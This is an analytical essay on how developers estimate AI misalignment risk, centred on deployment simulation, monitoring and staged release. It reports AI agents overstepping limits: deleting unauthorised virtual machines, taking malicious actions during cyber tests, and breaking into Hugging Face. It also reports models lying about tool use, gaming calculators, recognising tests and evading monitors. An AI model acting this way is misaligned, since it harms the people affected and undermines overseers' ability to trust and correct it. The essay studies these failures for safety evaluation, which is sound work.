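Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. This is close to a claim about the rate of failures, but it covers only very severe ones and applies to the model together with its safeguards. Developers don't claim that a good audit score proves a model safe in every situation.

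Anthropic has also revised its conclusion because of evidence from outside its list of scenarios. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimate of this risk from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cyber evaluations. It was reasonable to give a few incidents more weight than thousands of audit sessions, because a handful of severe failures can refute a claim that a clean record of this size could barely support.

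One of the eight main claims in the argument of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and still unknown is very unlikely. The report supports this claim with experience from earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, how the company trained its current models, and its alignment assessment. Scenario tests are fairly good evidence against misalignment that shows up in a large share of situations, since a model that misbehaved in 1% of them would almost certainly do so at least once in 1,600 varied scenarios. They are much weaker evidence if the model hides its misalignment during tests.

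Anthropic is more cautious about misalignment that depends on context. It says that the expected harm from severe misalignment of this kind is low, but not that such misalignment is very unlikely. It also says that safeguards, including monitoring, sandboxes and reviews of code changes, would probably prevent a catastrophe. Safeguards are a sensible response to failures like the payroll agent's, which no audit of this size can be expected to find. The report lists as limitations that such failures may be harder to find and more harmful than expected, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young could agree with much of Anthropic's argument, because it doesn't assume that behaviour in tested situations carries over to all the others.

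Automated monitoring covers far more cases than the scenarios do. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports that monitoring of internal traffic found attempts to get around classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions (individual model outputs). This is closer to measuring how often the behavior occurs in real use, though some of the traffic came from evaluations and monitors miss some attempts. A single task can also take many completions. If an office job takes 30, a rate of 0.01% per completion could mean a problem in up to 0.3% of jobs.

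Anthropic also reviewed about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of Opus 5's training. Automated tools summarised the episodes, various Claude models read around 400 transcripts in full, and a person checked noteworthy claims. Anthropic found overconfident answers and unrequested changes to code, but no clear evidence of unexpected coherent goals. A review this large can detect much rarer behaviour than the audit can, but only if the behaviour appears in the summaries, and a summary may omit a single odd command that matters. Training tasks are also not a sample of what customers ask for.

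Tests by outside organisations don't necessarily address alignment. According to Anthropic's announcement of Opus 5.5, METR, an independent evaluator, tested the model before release. METR (2026) says that its preliminary evaluation, based partly on five tasks, focused on how the model might speed up AI research, and that its summary does not assess alignment.

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic again judged the risk to be low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, thezvi writes that the model's greater abilities weakened parts of the argument, including the alignment assessment. Anthropic replied, in effect, that it had more evidence than its conclusion needed. That is a good answer if the remaining evidence is independent, but a good record with earlier models is less independent than it looks if the company judged those models partly by similar tests. thezvi tentatively agrees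 that the risk is low, but he worries that a company that only asks what has changed since the last model may dismiss each small change and keep an argument long after it stops being credible.

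## Can recorded conversations stand in for the situations a new model will meet?

Scenarios written by evaluators are not a random sample of real use, however many there are. A developer's records of what people asked an already released model to do are closer to one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI, where they work, could use such records to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. Their method, deployment simulation, has the new model continue conversations that people had with its predecessor.

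### How the method works

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Remove the old model's reply and have the new model write one.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and have an LLM grade the replies. The share it flags is the forecast.
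5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare.

For example, a user may have asked GPT-5.2 to add up a hotel bill. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI can have it answer the same message and check whether it falsely claims to have done the sum. That check makes this a scored prediction of the kind Chan proposed.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing search results. They filed one set of forecasts before the release, then improved the software and filed a second set after the release, but before anyone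 on the team had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI already had a test called Challenging Prompts, made of real conversations that earlier models had handled badly. Williams and colleagues compared how well this test and the simulation predicted whether a kind of disallowed content would become more or less common with a new model. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

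Those percentages represent 12 and 7 correct answers out of 13. Three of the older test's six misses concerned extremist content, where no model had failed any prompt, so the scores were tied and gave no prediction. Without those three, the simulation is right on nine of ten and the older test on seven. The ties are a weakness of the older test, but they account for much of the gap.

The 92% also depends on the condition about the size of the change. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% in its summary without mentioning the condition.

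The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a post about the research, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, as incidents per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
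| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across 60 combinations of behaviour and model, the forecasts correlated at 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some failures are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, and anyone who had seen GPT-5.2's rates would have expected a large gap. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for forecasts that repeat GPT-5.2's rates.

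The main registered test gave the same verdict. It scored each forecast $p$ by how surprising it made the outcome, $K$ failures in $N$ replies:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big[K\ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\Big].$$

A lower score is better. On average, the simulation did no better than assuming that nothing would change ($p = 0.66$). It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but the formula counts common failures much more than rare ones. The simulation's largest gain was on lying about tools, but its combined losses on fabricated facts and calculator hacking exceeded that gain.

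Williams and colleagues point out that many rates had barely changed, which makes a forecast of "no change" hard to beat. They also note that the simulation scored better than that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That is a fair explanation, but a developer has only the simulation's predictions and doesn't know beforehand which rates will change that much. Eight of the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of 1.5 or more, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of those eight cases.

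To predict whether a rate will rise or fall, it helps to compare the new model's simulated rate with the old model's simulated rate, as Williams and colleagues did, rather than with its real one. The simulation put harassment by GPT-5.2 at 37.6 per 100,000, well below the real rate of 56.0, and harassment by GPT-5.4 at 36.5. The two simulated rates suggest almost no change, which is closer to what happened than the large fall suggested by comparing 36.5 with 56.0.

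The simulation predicted rates more accurately than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories ($p = 0.047$). Williams and colleagues warn against treating this as confirmed, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts they filed before the release gave $p = 0.13$.

### Where the errors came from

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to work out a sum while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21 and suggested that the behaviour was disappearing, when it was about to triple.

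A forecast can go wrong because people's conversations have changed since the old model, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. To separate the two, write $r(X \to Y)$ for the failure rate when model $X$ answers conversations recorded from model $Y$, and $r(X)$ for the real rate. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again, which gives $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$. Then

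$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The first factor on the right changes only the conversations, and the second changes only the environment. The two factors can cancel each other out. For example, if the old conversations made a failure look half as common as it was and the environment made it look twice as common, the forecast would be exactly right by accident.

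Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that differed from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since fixed. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that the median environment error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

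This is good news, since engineers can improve an environment but cannot control what users will ask. But the factor of 2.5 comes from one pair of models released about three months apart for the same product, so it is weak evidence of what would happen after a bigger change. In a typical category, the rate also varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models, so the choice of weeks matters. Williams and colleagues now think they should have used only the latest weeks.

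Checking the forecasts after release is the best part of the method, but a developer can easily lose the ability to do it. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 card that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. It promises to make such checks a priority. Until it does, most of the published evidence on the method's accuracy comes from the original study.

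### Does coverage become a question of sample size?

Williams and colleagues claim that with representative conversations, the problem of coverage largely reduces to replaying enough of them and auditing them well enough to spot the failures. They would be right if the conversations came from the new model's future use. The evaluator would then have the ideal, a random sample of that use, and nobody would have to think of the dangerous situations in advance. The payroll agent's dangerous combination comes up once in 20,000 tasks, so a replay of 200,000 office tasks would contain it about ten times.

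Researchers can calculate how many conversations they need to detect a behaviour that occurs at a given rate. For GPT-5.4, they registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred in real conversations at a rate of about 0.003% or more. Their audit of 700,000 conversations found no new kinds. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that the audit would detect any that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour with a rate of 0.00286% would appear 20 times on average in a sample of this size, and would have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%.

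For 700,000 clean conversations, the 3/n rule would give a limit about seven times lower than 0.003%. The difference comes from not knowing what to look for. A rate of 0.003% would still allow about 29,000 incidents in a billion replies. For 200,000 conversations, the calculation that gave 0.003% gives a threshold of 0.01%.

OpenAI puts the lowest measurable frequency of a behaviour at one in 200,000 messages. If a behaviour occurs at that rate, a replay of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average, and about 37% of such replays would contain none.

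The quality of the audit is harder to establish, because only one case offers evidence that it notices new failures. The audit would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, if OpenAI had run it before the model's release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and Williams and colleagues call the case limited evidence.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a more direct test of a related system. OpenAI uses an LLM to monitor its employees' coding agents and rate any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. To test the monitor on unfamiliar misbehaviour, OpenAI removed one kind at a time from the monitor's instructions and had it rate known examples of that kind. The monitor still gave 95% of the level 3 cases a rating of at least 2, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3. People at OpenAI mainly review cases rated 3 or 4, so a severe failure of a new kind could be in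 the sample, and even be flagged, without anybody reading it. OpenAI says it is working on ways to bring unusual cases with lower ratings to people's attention.

To judge most kinds of dishonesty, the graders also rely on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. That reasoning may become less informative. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, reveals less in its chain of thought than earlier models did. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes Tomek Korbak, one of the study's main contributors, as "deeply worried" by the trend. If models stop writing down the reasoning that exposes their dishonesty, a larger sample of conversations will not help graders detect it.

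### What the recorded conversations leave out

Even a perfect audit of a huge sample covers only the kinds of conversation in it. Williams and colleagues left out business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, developers who connect the model to their own software through OpenAI's API, users of the coding agent Codex, and OpenAI's own staff. They also excluded temporary chats, users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and every conversation with an attached file. Most of these exclusions protect privacy or reflect technical limits, and the researchers state that their rates describe only the remaining conversations. An office agent that a firm runs through the API on its own files, for example, would be excluded both because it uses the API and because it works with files.

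Old conversations also come from people who knew what the old model could do. If a new model can book travel or move money, people will start asking it to, and no earlier conversation contains those requests. Attackers will also try things that would have been pointless before. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence of robustness to such a jump in capabilities. This is a serious limitation because developers most need a forecast when capabilities jump.

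Recorded conversations with many turns also differ from real use because the new model writes only the last reply, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. In *History Anchors*, some models behaved much worse when their history contained harmful actions. If the old model was careful, the new one always starts from a clean history in the simulation, whereas in real use its history would include any mistakes it had made. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, which suggests that this difference matters little in ordinary chat, though it could matter more for an agent that works for hours.

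Replaying recorded conversations can also miss rare, severe failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing it. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the riskier conversations and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns laboratory work with pathogens, and a model gives catastrophic help in one in 10,000 of those. Replaying 100,000 of these pathogen conversations should produce about ten failures. Dividing the measured rate by 1,000 then gives the overall rate, one in ten million.

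Oversampling conversations that look alarming could greatly reduce the testing needed, but the developer has to know where the failures are. If the failures are spread over conversations that look harmless, oversampling the alarming ones makes the estimate for the rest worse.

### Replaying an agent's work

Codex records raise a further problem because the reply to be replaced may involve hundreds of tool calls. The new model will try to open files and run commands, and its next step depends on the results. Running an unreleased agent on real systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast, so Williams and colleagues had another LLM simulate the tools' responses.

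They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex. The simulating LLM could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, and a database of earlier tool calls and their results. It also had read-only access to some network services. An LLM judge then saw the real and simulated versions side by side and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when it had all of them.

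That is impressive, although the team had tuned the simulator over eight rounds against this sort of judge. Later system cards, which used the newer GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, report 42% and 42.6% for newer models. The original session is also least useful when the new agent does something its predecessor did not. If the office agent opens a folder that no earlier agent opened, the simulator may have to make up the folder's contents. Surprising failures are most likely in these cases.

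Some evidence suggests that forecasts for agents work anyway. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of the model. In one case, a user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and may have destroyed unsaved work.

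OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the method to compare two models. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each did the final turn of the same 54,218 Codex tasks. The monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra (about one in 1,600 tasks) and 73 times for Sol (about one in 740). The difference is too large to be chance, and it is good evidence that, on average, Astra misbehaves less than Sol on the work OpenAI's employees give it. Neither model received the highest rating, which is for acting as part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/n rule, the upper limit on the rate of such behaviour is about one in 18,000 of these tasks, provided the monitor would recognise it.

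The same system card shows that this implies little about other work. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cyber challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions outside its assignment, which in this test included attacks on open-source projects. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, the number fell to 2 of 500. Employees' coding tasks may contain no situation like this, so replaying a million of them might never have revealed the behavior.

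### Do models recognise a replay?

One advantage of real conversations is that they rarely look like tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts and say which came from evaluations. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests. They also found metagaming, which is reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor the answer, in 0.12% of real conversations and 62% to 76% of transcripts from alignment tests.

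In that experiment GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, which is the easiest case. Astra's results for Codex are less reassuring. Its reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records. Those records came from a mix of models, so Astra may be more suspicious than they are in any setting. OpenAI also found that the difference in severe flags remained when it left out every task where either model had voiced a suspicion, though a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

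It also matters which situations make a model suspicious. According to a reply in the online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tool errors and unexpectedly changed files are one trigger, both in simulations and in real use. Williams and colleagues say that unexpected tool failures also often lead to misbehaviour. So even if suspicion is rare on average, it could be concentrated in the situations that matter most.

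### A public substitute

ChatGPT's records are private, so outside researchers cannot replay them. They can instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues had three newer models answer 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with the real rates. The average error was a factor of 2.44, against 1.75 with OpenAI's recent records. The WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 64% of cases, slightly better than guessing.

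Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. The predicted rates had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates. In six categories tied to agentic work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of their sample had at most two user messages and 3% were only a greeting. WildChat is a reasonable source of situations for testing a chatbot, but a poor one for testing the office agent.

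They also had an OpenAI model judge how 15 models from four companies replied to 10,000 WildChat messages. Eleven of these models had published scores from Anthropic's Petri, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. It's odd that everyday chats from 2023 rank models in nearly the same order as staged tests of deception and sabotage.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't choose between them. Models may have a general tendency to behave well that shows up everywhere, much like the general factor that Petrova and Burden found. Or Petri's overall score may largely reflect ordinary faults, such as complying too readily, in which case neither ranking is much evidence about high-stakes behaviour. Either way, 10,000 everyday conversations seem to be enough to rank models on this kind of score.

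Outsiders can run such replays, but only the developer has the real rates needed to check them. The published comparisons of simulated and real rates come from OpenAI and cover its own models. Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to repeat these comparisons with their own records.

### Learning from real use

Once a model is in use, its developer can monitor real tasks instead of guessing the mix of situations it will meet. With Astra, OpenAI extended its automated monitoring to all external use in which the model has tools. It hasn't published how many tasks that covers, but the number must be far larger than in any test suite. Such a record can reveal new uses, new attacks and failures too rare to appear in any replay, and it can show whether a forecast was right.

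A lack of alarms in recorded conversations is only as reliable as the monitor that checks them. OpenAI's monitor for internal use recognised 97.6% of severe cases in a set of 21 real transcripts, rated ten times each, and 69% in a set of 63 borderline ones. Somebody had to find those transcripts before OpenAI could label them, so the monitor may do worse on failures that nobody has noticed. OpenAI also reports that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when told to, and that this has happened mainly in tests designed to provoke such evasion.

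A staged release, in which a few customers get the model first, limits the damage while the vendor gathers evidence. Suppose customers would give an office agent 100 million tasks a week, and the vendor needs a day to notice a failure and switch the agent off. In that day, the payroll agent would mail out about 700 payrolls under a full release, but only about seven if 1% of customers had it. A week at the 1% stage would supply a million real tasks, far more than any set of written scenarios.

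Early customers are rarely typical, though. Nearly 200 partners tried GPT-5.5 before its release, and firms that sign up for early access probably supervise an agent more closely than most firms do. Attackers may also wait until a product is worth attacking. A first stage without problems is therefore weaker evidence about the next stage than you would expect from the number of tasks.

Monitoring also tends to find a failure only after it has happened. If a monitor catches each failure with probability $c$, then on average $1/c$ failures will have occurred by the first alarm, including the one that triggers it. A firm can tolerate this when an agent messages the wrong colleague, but less easily when it sends the payroll to a stranger. If the agent runs a power grid, the first failure could be catastrophic. A monitor can prevent failures by blocking actions before they take effect, but only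 if it recognises them in time.

Models can cause harm before they are released. In July 2026, during a test of their cyber skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since tightened its controls on training and testing. Before its staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent, the model had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use. OpenAI had no record of real use to rely on when deciding whether to give the first staff access, so it had to rely on tests and simulations.
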